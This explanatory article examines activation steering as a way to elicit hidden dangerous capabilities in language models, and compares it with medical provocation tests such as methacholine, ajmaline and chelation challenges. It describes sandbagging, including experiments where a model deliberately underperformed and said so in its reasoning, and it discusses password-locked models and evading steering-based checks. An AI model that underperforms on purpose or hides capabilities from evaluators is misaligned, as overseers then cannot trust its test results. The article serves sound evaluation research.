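# Amplifying a language model's internal activations to reveal hidden dangerous capabilities

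## What it means to amplify a model's activations, and why evaluators do it

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Developers and government institutes test such models for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, before deciding how to release them. In most of these tests, the evaluator enters a question and scores the answer. In activation steering, the evaluator also changes some of the model's internal numbers while it runs, without changing its trained weights, and checks whether the answers change. A model that failed a test may now pass it, or a model that behaved well may behave badly. Such a result is hard to interpret because steering may have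 exposed something the model already had or produced something new.

### Activations, directions and steering

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, and each layer then computes further vectors from what came before. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of this process on which later work on steering relies. Every layer takes its input from a running sum and adds its output back into that sum, which they named the residual stream. At any one token position:

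residual stream after layer ℓ = embedding + outputs of layers 1 to ℓ

In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small network transforms the information at each position. The layer adds the results to a running sum, where they stay unless a later layer cancels them. An evaluator who adds a vector to the sum at one layer can therefore affect all the computation that follows.

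The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions. A direction is a unit vector v in this space, and the projection of an activation h onto it, v·h, roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Steering along single directions works for many concepts, but others are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces. They add that a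 direction which reliably turns refusals on and off may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

The basic intervention is short:

h → h + αv

Here α is the strength, or dose. Suppose a model's activations were only three numbers, with h = (2, −1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. With α = 5, the evaluator adds (3, 0, 4) and gets (5, −1, 7), whose projection is 8.6, exactly 5 more than before. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same, but the length of the whole vector grows from about 3.7 to about 8.7. A large enough dose can give the later layers an input unlike any they processed in training. A negative α weakens the direction, and α = −3.6 would bring the original projection to zero. Strictly, amplification means strengthening a direction, but the word is also used loosely for the whole family of edits, including those that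 set the projection to a chosen value or remove it.

An evaluator can add the same vector whatever the prompt is, but, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, its effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes an early demonstration. The researchers subtracted a model's activations for the word "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and added the difference while the model continued the phrase "I hate you because". The unaltered model produced an insult, and the steered model produced a declaration of love. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, over 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. GPT-2-XL could already write about weddings,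 so the experiment shows that a vector can control a model's output, and an evaluator needs a further argument to conclude that it has revealed a concealed ability.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it, a difference that ordinary test scores can obscure. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In a test of French vocabulary, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from an evaluator when the model possesses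 it but the evaluator does not know a prompt that brings it out.

Write s(p) for the model's score under prompt p. What the model possesses is the highest s(p) over all reasonable prompts, while what the evaluator measures is the highest s(p) over the prompts tried. So:

best score over prompts tried ≤ best score over all reasonable prompts

A prompt-based test can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot establish that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might succeed where all the others failed. Nobody can try every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Yet the safety decision requires evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. As Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) explain in *Reference-Grafting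 Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, developers deploy a model because tests show that it cannot do something dangerous.

Attacks that alter a model's weights or activations can recover much more hidden knowledge than prompts can. Che and colleagues tested eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model originally scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. The method that best combined removal with preserved general ability lowered the score to 0.26, about what guessing would give. The best of six attacks that altered the model's weights or activations raised it back to 0.66. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised it only to 0.28, so an evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

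Che and colleagues compare this kind of safety margin to the way engineers design buildings to bear several times their intended load.

Their result supports going beyond prompts more than it supports steering, because the most effective attacks fine-tuned the model's weights. Some of those attacks also trained the model on biology papers, so it may have newly learned some of what it appeared to recall.

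### Why a capability may stay hidden

The simplest reason a model fails to show a capability is poor prompting. The evaluator has not found the wording, examples or format that brings the capability out, even though nothing conceals it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Turner and colleagues point to the large gains from asking models to reason step by step, and call the abilities that nobody yet knows how to draw out an "elicitation overhang".

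Refusal is different in that the evaluator can see it, but the test yields no score for the underlying skill. Users regularly find prompts that get past refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing, so evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could contribute to an attack.

Unlearning is shallow when a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model but only suppresses it. Che and colleagues were able to undo state-of-the-art unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. This failure is a bad one to miss, especially if the weights will be public, because the developer may believe the model is safe to release.

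A model sandbags when it strategically performs worse on an evaluation than it can. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of the experiments behind the term. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it got questions wrong that it answered correctly under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In both cases the researchers supplied the instruction or the motive. There is less evidence of sandbagging in ordinary testing. In *Why we're working on white box control*, staff at the UK AI Security Institute report that they searched transcripts of past test runs for reasoning about underperforming on purpose and found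 none. They thought it unlikely that they had missed sandbagging, but could not rule it out because sandbagging may look just like honest error.

A model can also underperform without any strategy of its own. According to Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, this could happen if training against refusals removes only the explicit ones, leaving a model that underperforms without saying so, or if malicious developers train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests.

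Missing a capability has similar immediate consequences whatever the cause. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that developers may release a model without appropriate safeguards, monitoring or access restrictions. But the cause affects what the evaluator does next. If the prompting was poor, the evaluator needs to improve the test, and if the model refused, the evaluator needs a version that doesn't. If unlearning was shallow, the developer has to treat the knowledge as still present. Sandbagging is the most damaging, because a model that strategically underperforms on one test gives the evaluator reason to doubt its results on the others. The cause also affects whether steering is likely to help. A small edit might restore a capability that one internal signal switches off, but if the evaluator merely prompted the model badly, there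 may be no such signal to reverse.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A model that sandbags is able to do a task but tends to hold that ability back. Evaluators need to distinguish capabilities, which are what a model can do, from dispositions, which are what it tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "propensities" for dispositions, illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system's skill at finding the most productive allocation is a capability. A habit of favouring one gender or age group when it allocates responsibility is a disposition, and it can lead to poor allocations even when the system is able to find good ones.

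Capabilities and dispositions also affect test results differently. In the standard model of test performance, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues extend, the chance of success on an item rises steadily with capability. But either too little or too much of a disposition can cause failure. For example, a system choosing between gambles will do badly if it is reckless or too cautious to act, so success requires a level of caution between those extremes.

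A correct answer to a hard question is difficult to produce by accident, so if steering raises a model's accuracy by a large amount, that suggests the knowledge was already in the model. But almost any language model can write a threatening or deceptive sentence. If one appears after an evaluator amplifies a direction associated with threats, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the model would have written it without the edit.

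### Model organisms and the password

To test whether steering recovers hidden capabilities, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. They therefore build model organisms, which are models they deliberately give a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two established ways to make one for sandbagging. Researchers can instruct an ordinary model to underperform, or train a model to perform well only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

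Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the second kind, the password-locked model. For their coding task, they used Deepseek-7B-Coder, a fairly strong programming model, and Pythia-1B, a much weaker one. They trained a copy of the strong model to do the task well, trained the weak model to attempt it, and collected solutions from both. They then trained another copy of the strong model to give the strong solutions when the prompt contained a password and the weak solutions otherwise. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Of the prompts paired with weak solutions, 80% contained a wrong password and the rest contained none, so that the model would perform well only when given the right one.

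The password lets evaluators measure what the model can do. Suppose the model solves 80% of problems with the password (its honest condition) and 30% without it (its locked condition). The 50-point gap is hidden capability. An evaluator who raises the score to 70% without the password has recovered four fifths of that gap. This only holds if the password itself doesn't help with the task, which Taylor and colleagues required of the models in their study. They also required the password to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percentage points on at least one task.

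A naturally hidden capability may be structured differently from one hidden by a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model can hard-code a simple conditional rule, whereas other models may hide a capability for much more complicated reasons that depend on context. They also deliberately trained the strong behaviour into their models, which may make it easier to elicit than a skill learned incidentally. The timing of the lock also made a difference in a toy task with very small transformers, where models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues think that real sandbaggers might be easier to catch if they reason openly about their strategy, or harder if they adapt to resist elicitation.

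These differences matter a lot for steering because a password lock is close to the ideal case, with one trigger, two conditions, and perhaps a single direction that separates them. Le and colleagues tested a less ideal case. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to fail whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, and they varied the wording of the cue so that no single phrase triggered the failure. Even so, the researchers had trained the model to underperform and knew how to turn that behavior off. Steering will probably work less well on a model whose developers did not plant anything than it does on model organisms.

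### Was the behaviour there before?

If steering raises a password-locked model's accuracy, an evaluator can type the password to check whether the model already had the ability. An ordinary model has no password, so the evaluator has to judge this from the steered result.

Whether a model already had a capability depends on how capability is defined. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model has a capability only if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics, yet no prompt may make it write eloquent mathematics, because its training text never combined the two. If steering activated both at once, the result would draw on parts the model already had, but under the prompt-based definition the model lacked the capability until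 the evaluator intervened. An evaluator might discount this result if users can only type prompts, but not if the weights are about to be published, since anyone who downloads them can make the same edit.

To test for a disposition, evaluators need to find out whether the unaltered model would act that way in circumstances it will actually meet. Producing deception by amplifying a direction for deception does not by itself show that it would. Doctors face a similar problem when they give a patient a drug to provoke a symptom, because a strong enough dose can provoke it in healthy people too. They judge such tests by their sensitivity, which is how often people with the disease test positive, and their specificity, which is how often people without it test negative.

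## How provocation tests work in medicine

In a provocation test, a doctor applies a stimulus that tends to bring out signs of a disease and measures the response. This can reveal a disease that an ordinary test misses. For example, doctors commonly look for asthma with spirometry, which measures how much air a patient can blow out and how quickly. *Diagnostic accuracy of spirometry in primary care* reports on 63 patients with asthma who had normal spirometry results and whom doctors could identify only by provoking their airways.

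Every patient should receive the same dose, or the same series of increasing doses, and the doctor should measure the response on a fixed scale. A cut-off chosen in advance separates positive results from negative ones. The doctor also needs a reference range, the spread of responses healthy people show to the same stimulus. Reference ranges can be hard to obtain because someone has to give the drug to people who don't need it.

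### The methacholine challenge for asthma

Methacholine acts like acetylcholine, a chemical that nerves release to make the muscle around the airways contract. It narrows the airways of people with asthma more than those of other people, and at lower doses. The patient first blows into a spirometer to measure their baseline FEV1, the volume of air breathed out in the first second. The patient then inhales 1 to 3 micrograms of methacholine, blows again, and repeats this at doses that double or quadruple each time. The test ends when FEV1 has fallen 20% below the baseline or the patient has taken the highest dose. Doctors call the dose that causes a 20% fall the provocative dose, or PD20. For a patient who starts at 3.0 litres, a 20% fall brings FEV1 to 2.4 litres. If FEV1 is 2.6 litres after 100 micrograms and 2.2 litres after 200, the PD20 is between those two doses.

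Laboratories used to report the concentration of the solution instead (the PC20). But two inhalers filled with the same solution can deliver different amounts of drug to the lungs, so results from different devices were hard to compare. European guidance now uses the delivered dose. The patient's condition before the test also affects the result. If the airways are already narrow, the same muscle contraction reduces airflow more, and a recent dose of asthma medicine can hide a response.

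The dose at which a patient responds is more informative than a positive or negative result alone. According to *Bronchial provocation tests in clinical practice*, a PC20 above 8 or 16 mg/ml rules out current asthma in most cases, and one below 1 mg/ml is almost diagnostic. Values from 1 to 8 mg/ml are intermediate, because other conditions can also make the airways react at those concentrations.

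### What a positive result is worth

Four measures describe how far to trust a result like this. They can be calculated from the spirometry study, which looked at a different lung disease, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Of the 48 patients with COPD, 44 tested positive. Of the 160 without it, 26 tested positive and 134 negative.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive: 44/48, or 92%.
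- Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative: 134/160, or 84%.
- Predictive value is the share of results that are right. For positive results it is 44/70, or 63%, and for negative results 134/138, or 97%.
- The likelihood ratio is how much a result changes the odds of disease.

For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For a negative result, it is:

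LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A doctor updates a diagnosis by multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio. In the COPD example, the odds before the test were 48 to 160, or 0.3, and LR+ is about 5.6. The odds after a positive result are therefore about 1.7, the same as the 44 true positives divided by the 26 false positives.

Doctors measure a test's sensitivity and specificity on people whose condition they already know. A patient who tests positive wants to know the predictive value, which is the chance that a positive result is correct and depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 2% of them have the disease. The test is positive for 18 of the 20 people who have the disease and 98 of the 980 who don't, so only 18 of the 116 positive results are correct, or about 15%. Negative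 results are far more reliable, since 882 out of 884 are correct. Raising the specificity to 99% would increase the predictive value to about 65%, while raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely help because it would add only two true positives.

Methacholine is better at ruling asthma out than ruling it in. According to the review *Asthma*, people with allergic rhinitis or COPD can also test positive, whereas a negative result is strong evidence against asthma in a patient who has symptoms and is not taking anti-inflammatory treatment. A negative result was weaker evidence in *Diagnostic work-up in patients with possible asthma referred to a university hospital*, where many of the patients judged likely to have asthma were taking inhaled steroids, which can suppress the response. Methacholine gave a negative result in 41% of the patients whom a specialist panel judged likely to have asthma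 and in 62% of those it judged unlikely to have it. The negative likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.66, which means a negative result cut the odds of asthma by only about a third.

Inhaled mannitol, a sugar alcohol, is better than methacholine at confirming asthma but worse at ruling it out. Methacholine acts directly on airway muscle, which can contract in anybody. Mannitol activates inflammatory cells involved in asthma, which then make the muscle contract, so a response depends on more of the disease process. *Diagnostic properties of inhaled mannitol in the diagnosis of asthma* describes a trial in an unselected sample of young adults, of whom 51 had asthma. Mannitol caused a reaction in 30 of those 51, a sensitivity of 58.8%, and in only three people without asthma, a specificity of 98.4%.

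All of these figures depend on knowing who has asthma, and there is no definitive test for it. *Comparison of mannitol and methacholine to predict exercise-induced bronchoconstriction* used the diagnosis of a respiratory physician who had seen everything except the results of the two tests under study. A physician who had seen those results might have relied on them, which would have made the tests look more accurate than they were.

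### Brugada syndrome: false positives or concealed disease?

Brugada syndrome is an inherited heart condition that can cause sudden death. Doctors diagnose it from the type 1 pattern, a characteristic raised curve on an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. In many patients the pattern comes and goes, so a normal ECG does not rule the syndrome out. Doctors who suspect it can inject ajmaline or a similar drug that blocks sodium channels, the pores that carry the current behind each heartbeat. Wilde, Amin and colleagues (2023), in *Use, misuse, and pitfalls of the drug challenge test*, explain that both the syndrome and the drug slow conduction in the same part of the heart, so the drug can bring out the pattern in a susceptible heart.

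The standard dose of ajmaline is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight, given over 5 to 10 minutes. The result is positive if the type 1 pattern appears and negative if the full dose does not produce it. If the doctor has to stop early without seeing the pattern, the result is inconclusive, because a larger dose might have produced it.

The pattern also appears in people nobody suspected of having the syndrome. *Type 1 Brugada Pattern May Be Provoked by Ajmaline in Some Healthy Subjects* (Ensam, Scrocco and colleagues, 2024) reports that three of 100 volunteers with normal hearts and no family history of sudden death tested positive after the full dose. With so few volunteers, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%. By contrast, *ECG Markers of Positive Drug Challenge With Ajmaline in Patients With Brugada Syndrome* (Tülümen, Kruska and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients whose doctors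 had a reason to test them.

| People given ajmaline | Number tested | Positive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened healthy volunteers | 100 | 3% | Ensam and colleagues |
| Controls in a study of another heart rhythm disorder | 66 | 4.5% | Wilde and colleagues |
| Patients with an extra electrical pathway in the heart | 124 | 16% | Wilde and colleagues |
| Patients with AVNRT, a generally benign rhythm disorder | 96 | 27% | Wilde and colleagues |
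| Consecutive patients sent for the test | 221 | 42% | Tülümen and colleagues |

Cardiologists disagree about what the unexpected positives mean. Hasdemir and colleagues, who found the 27% rate, titled their 2015 paper "High prevalence of concealed Brugada syndrome". In their view, the drug had revealed a disease that the resting ECG missed. Viskin and colleagues replied the same year with an article called "Everybody has Brugada syndrome until proven otherwise". The response rate alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it would be 27% whether the extra positives were true or false. *The Mechanism of Ajmaline and Thus Brugada Syndrome* describes the disease as "defined at its core as a particular response to these drugs", and if that were the whole definition, a false positive would be impossible.

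To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers need evidence that does not come from the drug. Ensam and colleagues made further ECG recordings of their three positive volunteers without ajmaline and never saw the pattern. They also found no harmful variants in *SCN5A*, the gene most closely associated with the syndrome, though three people are too few for this to be strong evidence. Follow-up of patients gives the concealed-disease reading some support. Among people without symptoms, Wilde and colleagues put the rate of dangerous heart rhythms at 0.29% a year in those with a drug-induced pattern and 0.88% in those whose pattern appears spontaneously. Patients who test negative do better still. A positive result therefore suggests a higher risk than a negative one, but a lower risk than the same pattern appearing without the drug. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a positive result may mark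 a vulnerability that becomes dangerous only later in life, but nobody has yet followed enough patients for long enough to find out.

Official diagnostic criteria have changed with the debate. Expert groups in 2002 and 2005 required evidence beyond a positive drug test. In 2013 they accepted a positive test alone, but in 2016 they required more evidence again. The current scoring system gives 3.5 points for a spontaneous pattern and 2 for a drug-induced one, which on its own is enough only for a "possible" diagnosis.

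The stricter rule makes sense because the disease is probably rare. Suppose that one person in 2,000 has it, that ajmaline detects every case, and that 3% of everyone else tests positive. Screening 10,000 people would find 5 true cases and about 300 false positives. Wilde and colleagues report that doses above 1 mg/kg produce more positives and lead to overdiagnosis. The consequences can be serious because many patients diagnosed with the syndrome receive an implanted defibrillator. *Role of Provocable Brugada ECG Pattern in The Correct Risk Stratification* attributes up to 70% of diagnoses to a drug test.

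### Provoked urine and the wrong reference range

Chelating agents are drugs that bind metals in the body and carry them out in the urine. Doctors use them to treat metal poisoning, and some practitioners also use them to diagnose it. The theory is that someone who has stored a lot of a metal will excrete more of it after taking the drug. Physicians introduced such a test for lead in the 1950s. It was particularly useful when exposure had ended some time earlier, because bone stores lead for years.

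Chelating drugs also raise metal excretion in people with ordinary amounts of metal in their bodies. In *Diagnostic Chelation Challenge with DMSA*, Frumkin, Manning and colleagues (2001) gave the chelator DMSA to 119 people who had worked in a plant with high levels of mercury and 101 people who had not. Before the drug, the exposed group excreted an average of 4.6 micrograms of mercury in 24 hours and the unexposed group 3.9. After it, the averages were 7.9 and 7.7. The upper limit of normal, defined as two standard deviations above the mean, was about 12 micrograms without the drug and 20 with it. Someone who excreted 15 micrograms after taking DMSA would therefore be normal, but would appear poisoned if the result were compared with the range for people who had not taken the drug.

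Some laboratories do compare provoked results with reference ranges for unprovoked people. A MosaicDX (2024) laboratory report covers urine collected for six hours after a one-gram dose of the chelator calcium EDTA. It lists a lead result of 3.9 beside a reference limit of 1.2, with a note in the comments that the reference intervals represent people under "non-provoked conditions". A reader who misses the note would conclude that the patient had more than three times the normal limit of lead.

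*Heavy metal chelation tests* (Hoet, Haufroid and Lison, 2020) describes a Belgian patient with nerve damage whose metal levels were normal in two sets of ordinary blood and urine tests. A physician then gave him two chelators and tested his urine for 34 metals. Compared with norms for unprovoked urine, his copper was ten times the supposed maximum, his mercury eight times and his lead seven times. He was diagnosed with severe heavy metal poisoning, although two surveys of his workplace found no significant exposure. He began taking chelators every four weeks, which put him at high risk of copper deficiency and could have worsened his nerve damage.

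Testing many metals also makes a false positive more likely. Hoet and colleagues note that laboratories often set the upper limit at the 95th percentile, so 5% of healthy people exceed it. If the 34 results were independent, a healthy person would have about an 83% chance of exceeding at least one limit, even with the correct ranges.

Advocates of the test answer the criticism about reference ranges by proposing to compare each patient's urine before and after the drug. The review *Chelation* recommends this, and argues that patients may not recognise or remember being exposed. Frumkin and colleagues also made this comparison. The increase was no larger in workers who had been exposed to mercury than in the others, and at least 8 of the 15 people with the strongest responses had never worked with it. The most likely reason is that the exposed workers had left the plant about six years earlier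 on average, while most mercury leaves the body within months. The test might therefore work better soon after exposure. But the study shows that although a valid reference range keeps healthy people from being classed as ill, the test still cannot identify ill people if they respond in the same way as healthy people.

*Recommendations for provoked challenge urine testing* (2013) reports that most versions of the test have no established reference ranges. Practitioners use different drugs and doses, and Hoet and colleagues found collection times from 3 to 24 hours, so each protocol would need its own range. The Oregon Medical Board's *Chelation Therapy* (2013) cautions doctors to treat a patient only after a blood test or another accepted unprovoked test confirms that the metal is present.

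### From patients to language models

The parts of a medical provocation test have rough equivalents when an evaluator amplifies a direction in a language model. The amplification is the stimulus, and the evaluator observes the model's response.

| Part of the test | Methacholine challenge | Activation amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Inhaled methacholine | A vector added along a chosen direction |
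| Dose | Micrograms delivered to the lungs | The strength α, compared with the length of the activation |
| Response | Fall in FEV1 | Change in accuracy, or in how often a behaviour appears |
| Cut-off | A 20% fall by a stated dose | A size of change fixed before the test |
| Reference range | Responses of people without asthma | Responses of models without the suspected trait, at the same dose |
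| Independent evidence | A physician's verdict | The password, if the model is a model organism |

The dose needs the same care as in the methacholine test. Adding a vector of length 5 to an activation of length 4 changes it drastically, but adding the same vector to an activation of length 100 changes it only slightly. An evaluator who reports only α is like a laboratory that reports the concentration in the inhaler without knowing how much reached the lungs. If a weak dose has no effect, the result is inconclusive, as when a doctor stops an ajmaline test early.

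Evaluators of language models can also make the error found in the urine tests, comparing a provoked result with an unprovoked range. Suppose an evaluator amplifies a direction associated with threats, and the model threatens someone in 20% of its answers, while ordinary models without amplification almost never do. The evaluator needs to know how often a harmless model would make threats under the same amplification. A random-direction control, which applies an equally strong push along a randomly drawn direction, shows what the disturbance alone can do, but not how a harmless model would respond to the threat direction itself. Evaluators also tend to try many directions, layers and strengths, and one of these may produce a striking result by chance, just as one of 34 metals may exceed its limit.

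The difference between methacholine and mannitol suggests how to choose a stimulus for a language model. An evaluator who pushes the model directly towards threatening language acts on the output, as methacholine acts on the muscle. If the evaluator instead changes how the model represents its situation, and the model then makes threats, those threats depend more on the model's own processing. By analogy with mannitol, the second approach should produce fewer false positives but miss more true cases, though the asthma results cannot establish this for language models.

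Evaluators have a large advantage over doctors because they can measure a test's sensitivity and specificity directly on password-locked models. The builders know what such a model can do and can type the password to prove it, whereas asthma and Brugada syndrome have no definitive test. But researchers may first measure a test's accuracy on unusually easy cases. In the first study to estimate the sensitivity of the Brugada drugs, published in 2000, all 11 carriers of a family *SCN5A* variant tested positive. In later studies, ajmaline's sensitivity in such carriers was 76% to 80%. The sensitivity of steering may fall similarly outside model organisms.

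A model may also adapt to the test. A patient's wish for a negative result does not make their airways less sensitive to methacholine, but a developer could train a model until amplifying a known direction no longer had any effect, without removing the capability it once exposed. A model trained on descriptions of the test might also learn to store the relevant information in another form. Sensitivity measured on last year's models may therefore not hold for this year's, even if the evaluator repeats the procedure exactly.

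There is also no population of healthy models from which to draw a reference range. Ensam and colleagues could recruit 100 unrelated volunteers and screen out anyone with a suspicious history. There are far fewer leading language models, many share training data or are derived from one another, and nobody can certify that any of them lacks a hidden capability. An evaluator can run the same model on thousands of prompts, but that is more like repeatedly testing one patient than testing a population.

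Without such a population, nobody knows how common hidden capabilities are, and a test's predictive value depends on how common they are. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result is correct about 15% of the time when 2% of the models tested have a hidden capability, and about 79% of the time when 30% do. An evaluator who reports a positive result from steering therefore also needs to state how likely they thought a hidden capability was before the test, and why.

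## Choosing the direction to amplify

An evaluator who wants to amplify a model's activations must first construct a direction to amplify. The residual stream of a seven-billion-parameter model can have 3,584 dimensions, and most directions in it are useless for this purpose. When Le and colleagues steered password-locked models along random directions, they recovered almost none of the hidden accuracy. Methods for finding a better direction differ mainly in what the evaluator needs to start with, which ranges from examples of honest behaviour to a single prompt.

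### Honest runs minus locked runs

The most direct method compares the model in its two conditions. The evaluator runs a set of questions with the password and without it, records the activation at one layer at the last token of each prompt, and averages each set. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (mean honest activation − mean locked activation) / (length of that difference)

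If the averages were (4, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 6), the difference would be (3, 0, −4). Its length is 5, so v = (0.6, 0, −0.8). Averaging cancels much of the variation between questions and keeps the consistent differences between the conditions.

This takes very little data. Le and colleagues normally used about 40 pairs of runs, but on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family two pairs recovered 97% of the accuracy gap on average, and five pairs recovered all of it. A single pair recovered 91%, though less reliably. The direction from two pairs had a cosine of 0.90 with the direction from the full set. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.)

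The direction also carries over from one topic to another. Le and colleagues computed it from grade-school science questions and used it to recover withheld knowledge of hazardous biology, which suggests that it tracks whether the model is withholding knowledge, regardless of topic. However, it does not carry over between different methods of making a model withhold knowledge. The direction for a model prompted to fail was nearly at right angles to the direction for a model locked by fine-tuning, and steering the second model along the first direction recovered about 0%. Even between separately trained models with the same kind of lock, recovery fell to between 48% and 76%.

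A difference of averages includes every difference between the two sets of prompts, even those unrelated to withholding. If every honest prompt contains a password, part of the direction may represent the password. Amplifying the direction can also affect some prompts differently from others. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt for computing such vectors. Vectors from all seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

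A larger problem is getting the honest runs. A model that withholds consistently and has no known password never produces one. An answer key doesn't help, because the evaluator can use it to identify wrong answers but not to get the activations that go with right ones. The method is also somewhat circular, since an evaluator who could make the model answer honestly could often just score the answers.

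The circularity is only partial, because a small honest sample on a harmless subject can be enough. Le and colleagues used a handful of unlocked runs on school science to recover about 90% of the gap on dangerous knowledge. But the sample has to come from the same kind of withholding, and the evaluator has to be confident that it is honest. Le and colleagues consider finding such a sample the hard part of using their method outside the laboratory. The other ways of choosing a direction all try to avoid needing an honest sample.

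### Sparse autoencoder features

An evaluator can instead look for the direction in a dictionary that somebody has already made. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a long list of directions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with almost every a equal to zero

The autoencoder's list of features usually has far more entries than the activation has coordinates, because models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Researchers examine the passages on which an entry is active, often with the help of another language model, and give it a label such as "deception" or "exam questions". The evaluator amplifies that feature by steering along its direction d. This method needs no honest sample, but it does need an autoencoder trained for this model and layer, and the evaluator must guess which concept matters.

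A feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, which may not match what happens when an evaluator amplifies it. Researchers at OpenAI studying a misaligned model made two shortlists of 100 features each, one by differences in activation and the other by differences in attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the output. The attribution list contained more features that could steer the misaligned model back towards good behaviour, or an aligned model away from it. The researchers compared both lists with the typical effects of randomly chosen features, which give a better reference range than the unsteered model.

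The relevant direction may also be missing from the dictionary. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) computed contrast directions for "evil", "sycophantic" and "hallucinating" behaviour in a Llama model and compared each with all 131,072 entries of a dictionary they had trained. The closest matches had cosine similarities of only 0.35, 0.38 and 0.26. Several entries together might still represent such a behaviour, but an evaluator choosing one entry by its label would miss that combination. A direction for withholding is probably more likely to be missing, because researchers train autoencoders mostly on ordinary text, on which a model would rarely withhold anything.

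Differences of averages seem to work better than autoencoders when both methods are possible. Le and colleagues trained an autoencoder with eight times as many entries as dimensions and recovered 74% of the gap on one model and 90% on another. With differences of averages, they recovered 88% and 102% (102% means the steered model slightly outscored the honest one).

### Differences between two versions of a model

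Developers usually make a model by fine-tuning an earlier one, and if the unwanted behaviour arose during fine-tuning, comparing the two versions may reveal it. In the simplest comparison, the evaluator runs both on the same unrelated text, takes the difference between their average activations, and steers along it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) reports that this works worse when the developer has mixed unrelated data into the fine-tuning, as a real developer probably would. Many model organisms are easier cases because researchers fine-tuned them on a single narrow subject.

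A crosscoder extends the autoencoder to two models. Each entry in its dictionary has a direction in each model, and if the direction in the second model has length zero, the entry belongs only to the first. Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare models from different developers. In a Qwen model, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and changing its strength turned censorship of sensitive topics on and off. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, and steering it controlled whether the model reproduced such text.

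Ordinary crosscoders favour dictionary entries that both models share, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. On synthetic data with known differences, this change let them find more of the true differences but also led to more false discoveries. They argue that an auditor should accept the extra false discoveries, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. Still, an entry that appears exclusive to one model may not be a real difference. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a publication of Anthropic's interpretability team, compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and consistently found nearly the same number of exclusive features in each. The exclusive features they could interpret were also similar between the two models and active in similar contexts.

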